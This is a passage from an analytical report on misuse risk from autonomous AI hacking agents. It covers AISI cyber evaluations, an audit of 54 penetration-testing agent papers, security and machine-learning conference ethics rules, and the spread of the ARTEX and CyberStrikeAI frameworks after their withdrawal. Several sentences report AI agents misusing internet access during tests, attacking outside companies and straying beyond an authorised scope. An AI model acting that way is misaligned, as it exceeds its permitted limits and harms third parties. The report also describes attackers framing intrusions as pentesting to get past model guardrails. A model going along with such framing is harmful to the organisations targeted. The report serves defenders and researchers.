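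It is harder to say whether such models can defeat the best-defended real systems. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if it can attack hardened real-world targets without human help, and a benchmark score alone cannot show whether a model meets that standard. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI considers its own results consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular, which tested only the earlier Astra model, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy follows many recommended practices, but the hardest targets in Irregular's benchmark are products that many skilled people have already tried to break.

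Evaluators can estimate misuse risk more accurately by testing models on real systems, with the owners' consent. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. One model, using less than £150 of tokens, found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

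Stronger containment can also make a test less realistic. AISI used to give agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, but restricted that access after agents misused it (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The restriction may lower the scores of agents that would have used the internet to find help.

### People and open-weight models

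A test of an agent working alone leaves out the person who would misuse it. That person might correct a mistake that would have ended the run, or fail to understand what the agent has found. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that tested this directly by comparing people with and without AI assistance. AISI commissioned the trial, which had 157 participants and ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Such a trial measures the marginal effect of AI much better than a benchmark does, but it takes months. This one ended before AISI recorded the large jump in ability that began with Mythos Preview in April.

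Scores for the leading models also describe systems that their developers can monitor and withdraw. For misuse, it often matters more when an open-weight model will reach the same level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

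Cheap models also make more attempts affordable. A full run on a test network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, or about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Those extra runs would be useful only if the weaker model had some chance of finishing, and on The Last Ones it did not get as far as an older mid-range Claude model.

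GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI tested, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of that attack and then stalled. AISI had made little effort to tune its setup for the open models, and it could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to keep track of a long task. If the problem was keeping track, a better scaffold alone might get it further.

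## What papers report and what conferences require

To judge how a published agent might be misused, a reader needs to know how it scored, what the researchers released, and what they did to limit harm. Researchers who build offensive agents usually describe how they protected outsiders during their experiments. They much less often report taking steps to limit later misuse by others, and few conferences require them to.

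### An audit of 54 papers on hacking agents

In the revised version of a paper first posted in 2025, Happe and Cito audited 54 papers that introduce autonomous agents for penetration testing. They coded each paper on eleven points, including how its researchers protected outsiders during the experiment, whether they recognised that their work was dual-use, what they did about it and what they released.

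| What the researchers reported | Papers | Share of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections for the experiment | 49 | 91% |
| That their work is dual-use | 31 | 57% |
| Releasing source code | 21 | 39% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Withholding or gating code for stated security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| That better future models will raise the work's potential for abuse | 2 | 4% |

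A measure protects the public only if it changes what outsiders receive, who receives it, or how well potential victims can defend themselves. Safeguards on the experiment itself don't protect the public, because they don't carry over when someone else downloads the agent.

Forty-nine papers described protections for the experiment but only 31 recognised dual use, so at least 18 described protections without recognising dual use. Only eight papers reported a concrete countermeasure, so at least 23 of the 31 recognised the problem without reporting one.

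In the audit, 19 of the 27 papers that released code or prompts (70%) recognised dual use, compared with 12 of the 27 that released neither (44%). This does not support the idea that researchers who release their code are less careful than those who withhold it. Researchers who release an attack tool may feel more need to justify it, or reviewers may ask them to. With groups this small, chance could also explain much of the gap.

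Of the 27 papers that released nothing, only four gave security reasons or offered gated access. The other 23 did not mention availability. Some of those teams may have had commercial reasons, or may never have prepared the code for release. Unreleased code is harder to misuse whatever the reason, but its absence is weak evidence that the researchers considered misuse.

Only two papers, the smallest count in the table, said that better models would make the work easier to abuse. This may be the table's most important figure, because the same scaffold usually becomes more capable with a newer model, as it did in Deng and colleagues' tests. If a researcher judges a release harmless because today's model usually fails, that judgement may soon be out of date.

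### How much the audit can support

One person did most of the coding. Some of the eleven points are easy to check, such as whether a paper links to its code, but others need judgement. One reader might count a sentence saying that the agent is "for ethical use only" as recognising dual use, while another might see it as boilerplate. If a second coder disagreed about three papers, a figure would move by more than five percentage points, which would matter for the comparison between 70% and 44% but would not close the gap between 91% and 15%.

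The audit also measures what researchers wrote, which may differ from what they did. A team could have warned software vendors or delayed its release without mentioning it, so the 15% may understate how many took countermeasures. The 91% could be too high, because a team can describe a sandbox as isolated without having tested it, as Anthropic's incidents showed.

Happe and Cito build offensive agents and released the code for Cochise, so they know from experience the choices that researchers face, but they also have a stake in which choices look reasonable.

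For the question of benchmark-only evaluation, the audit's most important limit is that it excludes general-purpose methods and benchmarks. The potential for misuse is hard to miss when building a hacking agent, but someone who improves an agent's memory for office work may never think about it. Recognition of dual use could therefore well be rarer in general agent research, though the audit includes no figure for it. In the neighbouring field of language technology security, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found "alarming gaps" in how researchers approached minimising harm and disclosing flaws responsibly.

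### From the Menlo Report to ethics committees

Ethics rules in computer security developed mainly in response to harm from experiments. In 2009, researchers were debating whether they could ethically infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to study them. That debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, a framework for ethical research on information technology that security conferences still cite.

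The report has four principles. Respect for persons covers people's right to decide whether to take part. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh possible harms against benefits and reduce the harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. Respect for law and public interest includes obeying the law and being open about methods.

A benchmark-only experiment with invented customers largely satisfies the first principle because it has no participants whose consent the researchers need, although people whom a criminal later attacks with the agent framework will not have consented. The experiment does much less to satisfy the second principle, because most of the framework's benefits and harms arise after its release.

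In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues traced how these ideas reached the four leading security conferences. They analysed 99 calls for papers, the documents in which conferences state their rules for authors, and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. The USENIX Security Symposium first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in a single sentence. NDSS followed in 2015, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) in 2017. None of them cited the Menlo Report until IEEE S&P did in 2022, ten years after it appeared.

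Interviewees attributed some of the later rules to a paper that IEEE S&P accepted for 2021. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had submitted deliberately vulnerable changes to Linux without its maintainers' consent. People objected to the experiment itself, so it is unsurprising that researchers find it more natural to report how they ran a test than what might follow from publishing it.

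USENIX Security and IEEE S&P set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. Committee chairs told Hantke and colleagues that a reviewer first flags a paper, then one or two committee members examine it and question the authors. The committee can recommend rejection, but the programme chairs decide. This process depends on a reviewer noticing a problem, and a statement that all experiments ran on benchmarks may reassure a reviewer who is thinking only about the experiments.

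### Current rules at security conferences

USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory in 2025. Hantke and colleagues report that the rule surprised many authors and that the conference rejected more than 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section.

For 2026, USENIX required an appendix of up to one page, normally with an analysis of everyone the work might affect. Authors had to consider the effects of both the research and its publication, "now and in the future". They also had to describe which harms they had reduced and which they had not, and explain separately why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

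A statement that the work was evaluated only on benchmarks would not meet this standard, because it leaves out the effects of publication. USENIX also warned authors not to assume that the ethical analysis of similar earlier work applied to their own, since new knowledge and technology can change the balance of harms and benefits. This warning is especially relevant to agents, whose abilities change with each new model.

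USENIX then relaxed the rule, and for the 2027 symposium the appendix is only recommended. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of the research and its implications, and can reject a paper or ask for more information. But USENIX now expects most papers that use established approaches to need little ethical analysis. A team that tested a new planner on a familiar benchmark could easily conclude that its paper is one of these.

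IEEE S&P has moved in the opposite direction. *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* required an ethics section in every paper, but authors who saw nothing to discuss could write "None". For 2027, the conference expects that answer to be rare and encourages authors who give it to explain how they reached it. Authors who develop new tools should also discuss in detail whether and how someone could use those tools for harm. Of the four conferences, IEEE S&P comes closest to asking directly about misuse, and a statement about the test environment would not answer that question.

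The 2026 ACM CCS *Call for Papers* required an ethics appendix only for papers with potential ethical concerns, and asked authors to include one if in doubt. Those authors had to follow the 2026 USENIX policy. The rule demands a lot of authors who recognise a concern, but does little to prompt others to look for one.

NDSS makes the ethics section optional but requires authors to address the possible negative consequences of publishing. It can reject a paper that does not, regardless of scientific merit. NDSS kept this wording for 2027. On a strict reading, stating that the work was evaluated only on benchmarks does not meet the requirement, but an author who believes the work raises no ethical issue can leave the section out.

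These conferences often enforce openness more firmly than discussion of misuse. In 2026, USENIX made acceptance conditional on shared code and data staying public, and under its *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who failed to share risked immediate rejection. They could withhold material to stop attackers using it before defences were in place, but they had to explain why. For 2027, USENIX still requires an appendix on the availability of code and data, but the ethics appendix is now voluntary. Authors who keep their code private for security reasons can let reviewers examine it in confidence.

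### Machine-learning conferences

Most papers on general agent methods would fall outside the scope of these security conferences. NDSS may reject a paper without review if its main contribution is in AI. Papers on general agent methods, where benchmark-only statements are most tempting, therefore usually go to machine-learning conferences, whose rules developed separately.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact, including its ethical aspects and possible effects on society. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could say so. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements in *AI Ethics Statements* and analysed how willing authors were to discuss harms alongside benefits. They concluded that such a requirement needs the right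 incentives, clear guidance, and openness about how the conference uses the statements.

NeurIPS requires the checklist and rejects papers that omit it without reviewing them. The checklist covers the work's possible effects on society and the safeguards for releasing material with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer that a question does not apply, but they have to justify the answer. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which informs the checklist, covers harm from the research process and the wider effects of the work. NeurIPS (2026) also recruited ethics reviewers to examine up to five papers each, mostly over two weeks in July, when the experiments would normally have been finished.

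Whether a paper on a general method should discuss misuse depends largely on how its authors interpret one part of the checklist's guidance. Under it, authors should mention a harmful application if their work leads to it directly. For example, someone who improves an image generator should mention faked images, but someone who develops a general way to train neural networks need not mention that it could speed up the training of systems that fake images.

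A planning method for agents falls somewhere between these examples. Like a training algorithm, it has many uses, but adapting it for harmful work can take few changes. If Cochise needs little more than a new prompt to do ordinary system administration, a system administration agent could presumably be adapted for attacks in a similar way, given a model that will carry them out. Researchers who show that their method improves long tasks involving commands or web browsing should therefore probably mention misuse. A method that only improves arithmetic is much less directly useful for harm.

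The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has required an impact statement since 2024, but authors who expect only the familiar consequences of advancing machine learning can use a stock sentence saying they see none that need highlighting. A statement that the work was evaluated only on benchmarks is more informative than that sentence, though it does not address misuse. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has a code of ethics but only encourages authors to add an ethics statement.

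| Conference | What authors must provide | Is a benchmark-only statement enough? |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Analysis of harms and of the decision to publish | No |
| USENIX Security 2027 | No ethics appendix, though one is recommended | Enough to submit, but reviewers may ask for more |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | Ethics section, which may read "None" | Yes, unless reviewers raise a concern |
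| IEEE S&P 2027 | Ethics disclosure; for new tools, authors should discuss harmful uses | Not for a new tool |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Ethics appendix if the work raises potential concerns | Not if the appendix is required |
| NDSS 2026 and 2027 | Attention to the consequences of publishing; separate section optional | No, on a strict reading |
| NeurIPS | Checklist with justified answers | Only partly, because it does not cover effects on society |
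| ICML | Impact statement, which may be a stock sentence | Usually |
| ICLR | No ethics statement, though one is encouraged | Yes, unless reviewers raise a concern |

### Whether discussion leads to mitigation

Happe and Cito predict that rules that only ask authors to discuss misuse will not lead them to reduce it. Their audit makes this plausible, since most of the researchers who recognised dual use reported no countermeasure. Authors can discuss a risk in a few sentences, but withholding code or vetting users takes work and can make a paper less useful to other researchers.

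Conferences may also find it easier to check that a section exists than to judge its quality. The rejections at USENIX Security in 2025 show that a conference can enforce a requirement to include one. Some researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues warned that too much regulation would encourage mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the section.

Still, the audit can't show that discussion has no effect. It doesn't compare similar papers written with and without a mandatory ethics section, and some researchers may have changed their release plans while writing one. A written explanation also gives reviewers something to challenge. If authors say their code adds little to existing tools, a reviewer can ask for a comparison with a plain coding agent. That would be harder if the authors had only described their sandbox.

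Conference rules on newly discovered vulnerabilities are a better model. IEEE S&P requires authors to disclose these vulnerabilities by the rebuttal deadline, when replies to reviewers are due, and allows longer delays only in exceptional cases. Because the rule sets a specific task and a date, reviewers can ask whether authors complied. Disclosure also protects people outside the laboratory, because the vendor can start on a fix.

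A vendor can repair a flaw in a website, but dual-use agents have no equally obvious remedy, because nobody can change the fact that a planning method also helps attackers. Conferences could still require specific evidence, such as a comparison with existing tools or a reason for releasing each component. Happe and Cito's prediction is therefore more convincing for rules that accept any discussion at all than for rules that make authors justify a particular release.

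USENIX Security's change of policy offers a chance to test whether a mandatory appendix leads to more countermeasures or only to more discussion. Researchers could compare papers on offensive agents from 2026, when the appendix was mandatory, with those from 2027. If discussion declines but countermeasures stay equally common, the requirement probably achieved little beyond discussion. There may be too few such papers for a clear answer, and the agents and the public debate will also have changed between the two years.

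### A checklist for authors

The gaps in the audit and the stricter conference rules suggest seven questions for authors to answer. A benchmark-only statement usually addresses the third, and the others concern what happens after publication.

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which harmful tasks could the method help with? | Specific tasks that need the same skills, and the kind of attacker who would gain most |
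| How much does it add to existing tools? | A comparison with a plain agent, using both a leading model and a small open-weight one |
| How did the experiment protect outsiders? | What the agent could reach, and how the team checked |
| What will readers receive? | A list of the prompts, code, data and weights, and the work needed to reuse each for harm |
| What reduces misuse after publication? | Measures already taken, and the risks that remain |
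| What would a stronger model change? | A test with the newest model available, or a date for reviewing the decision |
| Why publish in this form? | The expected benefits and harms, with a reason for releasing or withholding each component |

The answers can be short, and sometimes the answer will be that the risk is small. For example, a university team might develop a method that helps an agent recover from errors, test it on simulated office work and plan to release the code. Readers of a benchmark-only statement would learn that every tool was simulated and that no real account was at risk.

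To answer the other questions, the team could add that the method might also help an agent persist through a long intrusion. It could test this by running its scaffold and a plain coding agent on an isolated practice network. If the scaffold made no difference with a leading model but doubled the success rate of a small open-weight one, the team would have found a risk that its office benchmark could not reveal. It could then release the code for the office experiments, leave out the security-tool interfaces it built for the comparison, and tell readers that others could rebuild them.

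That extra test takes time and would be excessive for every small change to a prompt. It is more reasonable for a method whose main claimed benefit is that agents can work longer without help, since an attacker would value that too. A team without the skills to run a hacking test safely could answer the second question from published comparisons and state that it had not measured the effect itself.

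## What happened after offensive agent frameworks were made public

Researchers who withdraw an agent's code can't delete the copies other people have made. In autumn 2026 the owners of two offensive agent frameworks, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, took them down after attackers had used them against real organisations, but copies of both remained online. In one large count of ARTEX installations, about 90% first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code.

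### ARTEX from July to December 2026

ARTEX is an autonomous penetration testing framework that connects to a language model of the user's choice and creates several agents that specialise in different hacking tasks. The user runs it on their own server, opens its control page in a browser and describes a goal in ordinary language. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, a developer with the username Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. The developer said it was for authorised testing within a defined scope.

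The project was more likely released in July than in August, the month Greig (2026) gives in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*. The FBI estimates that it collected 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks) within ten weeks. A project published in August would have been public for slightly less than ten weeks when the developer withdrew it on 8 October.

Attackers adopted ARTEX almost immediately. The FBI traces malicious use to at least August and lists ten targeted sectors, including finance, government, energy and healthcare. In South Korea, attackers seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Greig also describes an Amazon investigation of several groups with links to China. One operation stole credentials for AI models and used them to pay for agents that searched for more credentials. Another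 campaign used live deepfakes to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

State-linked groups also used ARTEX, and The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) summarises two cases. On 21 October, Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to attack customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. In several of these attacks, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a campaign by a China-based group, Vapor Panda, against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The attackers planted malware at nine of them.

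In one version of its alert, the FBI says that the ConnectWise attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. The version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, which matches Microsoft's account as reported by The Hacker News. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many organisations the agents tried to enter than of how many they entered.

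Security companies had already linked ARTEX to state-aligned intrusions when its developer withdrew it on 8 October. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, quotes a statement in which the developer called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" and denied any connection with the attacks. The developer also said that ARTEX would become closed-source and receive no more updates.

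An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, roughly ten times the FBI's estimate for the original. It also had more than 6,900 forks (separate copies that others can change). On 20 November alone, people made a new fork about every two minutes, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Cox spoke to several people who were distributing copies.

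The FBI also says people can get the framework through archived copies and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO. The Hacker News describes ARTEX-Pro as a renamed fork, so the commercial edition may not come from the original developer.

On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group published advice on defending against ARTEX and similar tools in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). On 16 November, the group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. In September, it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. According to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026), the group's November findings included a framework that had turned flaws into working attacks by itself in real intrusions.

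The FBI issued a second notice on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the bureau's current term for artificial intelligence. In the notice, the bureau treats ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks and adds law enforcement to the list of targets. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted, or announce any arrests.

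The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks. It gave no figure and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins, so the total number of victims is unknown. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the framework to the technology outages of mid-November 2026, which began around the time of the first FBI alert.

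### How many copies were running

The published counts of ARTEX range from about 1,500 to more than 8,000, mainly because they measure different things. Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* on 5 November that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found 1,465 machines with exposed consoles. The FBI's alert of 13 November gives over 1,600, which Greig attributes to the same Censys research. This higher number may come from a later scan.

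The much larger figure comes from the security company Intezer, whose results The Hacker News reports. Intezer searched crawl data that another company, Validin, had collected between 1 June and 24 November. It recognised ARTEX consoles by their browser tab icon, which is the same in every known build, including the English translation and renamed forks. It counted every internet address where a console had appeared at any point in that period.

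| Count | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,465 (Censys) | Published 5 November | Machines with an exposed console |
| Over 1,600 (FBI, from Censys) | Early November | Exposed consoles |
| 8,427 (Intezer) | 1 June to 24 November | All addresses where a console appeared at any time |
| 7,596 (Intezer) | 8 October to 24 November | The part of the 8,427 first seen after the withdrawal |
| About 4,200 (Intezer) | Last week of the data | Consoles online that week |

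The last row is the Intezer figure closest to the Censys count, because it excludes consoles that had already gone offline. Half of all consoles stayed reachable for about eight days or less, but 1,458 lasted at least 30 days.

The withdrawal clearly did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but the figures don't show that it made the tool spread faster, which The Hacker News implies by writing that "the opposite happened". Intezer saw fewer than ten new consoles a week in August and between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. But 831 consoles had already appeared by 8 October. Most of these must date from September and early October, when an average of well over 100 new ones appeared each week, so adoption was growing fast before the developer acted. Reports of successful attacks were also publicising the tool, and it might have spread even faster without the withdrawal.

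The English translation can't explain most of the later growth either, since 80% of consoles with a readable title were in Chinese and only 19% in English. These shares reflect which build people installed, not necessarily the language they speak.

The counts also don't measure the number of attackers, because many of the consoles belong to researchers and to red teams, which attack their own organisation or a client's to test its defences. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the instances Censys found were running alongside other malicious tools, but penetration testers often run such tools too. A console that moves to a new server also counts twice in Intezer's data. But scans miss every copy behind a firewall or on a private network, so the FBI thinks the true number of deployments is probably much higher.

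### CyberStrikeAI and its new owner

A lone developer withdrew ARTEX. The outcome was much the same for CyberStrikeAI, although it had a company behind it. Its front page on GitHub carried an instruction to use it only on systems the user owned or had explicit permission to test. The framework also offered human oversight, a record of evidence and a way to replay the agents' actions. These features help an honest tester keep control and show a client what happened but, like the approval prompts in other scaffolds, they do little to restrain an attacker.

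ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. In November, after attackers had abused the open-source version, ThreatBook discontinued it and permanently removed it from GitHub and similar sites, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The project had more than 1,300 forks by then, and independent forks stayed online. In one campaign that Kaspersky disclosed in November, attackers used the framework against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America and progressed from reconnaissance to full control of a network.

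Buying the project gave ThreatBook control of the official version but not of the copies people already had. Open-source licences generally let people keep and share them, and a new owner cannot easily revoke that permission.

Withdrawal also harms legitimate users. ThreatBook warned them to question the safety of any forks they find elsewhere. Testers who relied on CyberStrikeAI must now either give it up or trust a stranger's fork, which might contain malicious code. Attackers face the same risk, but probably have less to lose than a company running the tool inside its own network.

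### One intrusion, minute by minute

In December, Microsoft published an analysis of an attack on an internet provider in which the intruder used CyberStrikeAI. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that the operation was already searching subscriber records seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, and that by 13 minutes it had placed files on three more servers that would let it control them. Defenders contained the attack within a few hours.

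After the first server was compromised, the operation collected data, spread to other servers and set up connections between them, largely in parallel.

The framework also recovered from failures. When the network blocked its direct outbound connections, it found a route through another of the provider's servers within minutes. When attempts failed, it changed its settings and retried without waiting for the operator. In this real attack, the framework used the same abilities that make an agent better at repairing software.

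The timings somewhat overstate the attacker's speed because they leave out any preparation before the first recovered command. They also come from one intrusion, and Microsoft had reason to choose a striking one. It is unclear how much a human guided the individual steps.

Speed seems to be the main advantage these frameworks give attackers. CISA says they use the same tactics against the same vulnerabilities as before, only faster and against more organisations at once. The FBI adds that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous network traffic, which may set off alerts, but that the attack can be over before defenders coordinate a response. It therefore recommends that organisations automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, and have staff review those decisions afterwards. The internet provider took a few hours to contain the attack, which would probably have been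 respectable against a human intruder, but this attacker needed only minutes to reach customer data.

According to The Hacker News, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far. This distinguishes those campaigns from the incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked outside companies during tests. An attacker using ARTEX sets the goal, and the agents decide much of how to reach it.

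### What the framework and the model each contribute

ARTEX has no model of its own, so every attack combined its agents and tools with a model from another developer. Users can connect leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the FBI most often found Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's Flash family, on the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. The FBI says these models are popular because they balance ability with low cost and have no observable guardrails when someone presents an attack as penetration testing.

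The FBI says ARTEX enabled people with minimal technical expertise to run complex operations against several targets at once. Italy's incident-response team, CSIRT Italia, says automated agents let even loosely organised attackers achieve effectiveness and scale that used to depend on skilled operators. Both are judgements from investigations. Measuring ARTEX's own contribution would require giving people of similar skill the same model with and without the framework and comparing the results.

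In Deng and colleagues' experiments, scaffolds made less difference as models improved. Attackers who choose a cheap, compliant model over the strongest one may therefore gain more from a good scaffold. The FBI did not publish success rates by model, so this remains a hypothesis.

The model also seems to cost more than the framework. In the Amazon case, attackers stole access to AI models to keep their operation running. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* describes a similar case from March 2026, when someone tried to run HexStrike AI, a free framework that lets an agent operate more than 150 security programs, through a model server that was open to the internet. The server's owner would have paid for the computing.

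ARTEX also had public rivals, including HexStrike, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and Cairn, which are all on CISA's list of offensive frameworks. PentAGI and Cairn were online before Intezer's data begins in June. Without ARTEX, many of its users could have used one of these tools instead. But by the same icon-based method, ARTEX was by far the most widely deployed despite being the newest, although Intezer's totals for PentAGI and Cairn are undercounts. It probably attracted people who would not have used the older tools, or not as soon. It is unknown how many of them were attackers, so ARTEX's marginal risk is hard to estimate.

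### General-purpose scaffolds and research code

Some attackers have used scaffolds not designed for hacking. In an attack on Taiwan's government, the operator combined two open-source agent projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and added a component that could coordinate up to eight agents in parallel. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the operation reached the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government suppliers and a government email system. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without publicly blaming a state.

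The earliest ARTEX misuse that the FBI has traced dates from the same month. So while some attackers were adopting a ready-made hacking framework, at least one could already build something comparable from general-purpose projects. Assembling these and adding a coordinator takes more skill than installing ARTEX, but the projects supplied much of what the operator needed.

The evidence on DeepSeek Harness, a scaffold from the model developer DeepSeek, is weaker. Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies named it in November in warnings about automated attacks, alongside ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and PentAGI. The Hacker News, which reported the warnings, does not describe a specific intrusion that used it. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), but that report does not break them down by tool.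 Attackers reportedly use DeepSeek Harness, but it is unclear how much it has helped them.

The Taiwan attack is relevant to research on general agent methods because it shows that attackers can use ordinary agent software that contains nothing specific to hacking. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are less directly relevant, because their developers built them to attack computer systems and packaged them for people who wanted to do so. A research team, by contrast, often publishes only the scripts that reproduce its experiments, and a stranger would have to turn those into a usable tool.

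The two cases also do not show how often published agents lead to harm. They became well known because attackers used them, and the FBI does not issue alerts about frameworks that attackers ignore. In Happe and Cito's audit, 21 of 54 papers on hacking agents released their code. CISA named only five frameworks, all built specifically for offensive work, but attackers may have misused tools that are not on its list.

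Incident reports can show that attackers used a named framework, but they are poor evidence about the influence of published methods. The developer of an attack framework might take a planning or memory method from a paper about office work and write new code for it. Investigators who seized the attacker's server might then not recognise where the idea came from.

The cases do show that planning to withdraw code if someone misuses it gives very little protection against misuse. ARTEX had been public for only about ten weeks, and the earliest known abuse came within weeks of its release. By the time there was enough evidence of harm to justify withdrawing it, too many copies existed for withdrawal to work. Removing the original ended the developer's own updates, but other people were soon maintaining and translating their own versions.

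### What defenders gain

Developers published these frameworks for penetration testing, and some organisations use them that way. Kali Linux, an operating system that many testers use, now includes HexStrike AI. In its December notice, the FBI encourages automated testing because traditional penetration tests happen only periodically and measure how well a network resists attackers working at human speed. It says automated tests can help network owners find routes to greater access before an attacker does. The UK AI Security Institute's inexpensive test of its own cloud systems suggests that the benefit can be large.

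There is no count of repaired weaknesses to compare with the counts of consoles. Finding a weakness helps a defender only if someone fixes it, which may take weeks in a large organisation, while an attacker can use it at once. Automated testing is therefore most useful to organisations that can act on the results quickly, which tend to be well defended already.

Defenders can also study public code. Intezer could count ARTEX consoles because the forks kept the original icon, and the FBI could tell organisations to search their records for the name "artex". Operators can change these clues, so they may not last. The security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 builds from 11 forks and found agents that replaced blocked network addresses within minutes. The Hacker News recommends watching for behaviour that forks share, such as sign-in attempts at exact one-second intervals, because a list of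 known addresses soon goes out of date.

Honest testers also have trouble keeping agents inside the agreed scope. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes running ARTEX with GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, against the website of Joensen's employer, Baldur Security. The agents quickly began considering companies that resembled the target but had nothing to do with the test. An out-of-date internet record can also lead agents to an address that now belongs to someone else. The client's permission would not cover an attack in either case. Baldur sells penetration testing, so it benefits from exposing an automated competitor's faults, but one of Anthropic's models made a similar mistake during a test.

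Joensen also tricked ARTEX into attacking its own server, which wasted its operator's model budget. Defenders may be able to use such decoys against real intruders until the forks' developers fix the weakness.

The defensive case for automated testing does not by itself justify publishing the tools without restrictions. A large company can buy the same kind of testing from a vendor that checks who its customers are and whether they own the target. Free public tools matter more to small organisations and independent researchers, who may be unable to afford a commercial service and have few other ways to test their systems against the same agents.

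## Ways to restrict release and access

Withdrawing a public agent framework leaves other people's copies in circulation, as happened with ARTEX, so authors have to decide before publication what to release, when and to whom. Providers of hosted models can intervene later, because an attacker using one needs the provider's servers at every step. Whether either group should restrict access depends partly on whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, which is an older dispute.

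### When publication helps defenders

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but held back the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released them in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer-security practice of warning a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed ideas from computer security that may not fit AI.

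In their account, publication reduces misuse if it helps defenders more than attackers. It helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. It helps defenders a lot if it prompts more people to look for a solution, an effective solution exists, and the solution is easy to spread. Software flaws usually meet the last two conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, building by building.

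The people who gain most from a publication have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the Goldilocks zone, and where it falls depends on what authors release. Releasing code mainly helps less skilled attackers, because skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper, while releasing trained weights mainly helps people who can't afford to train the model.

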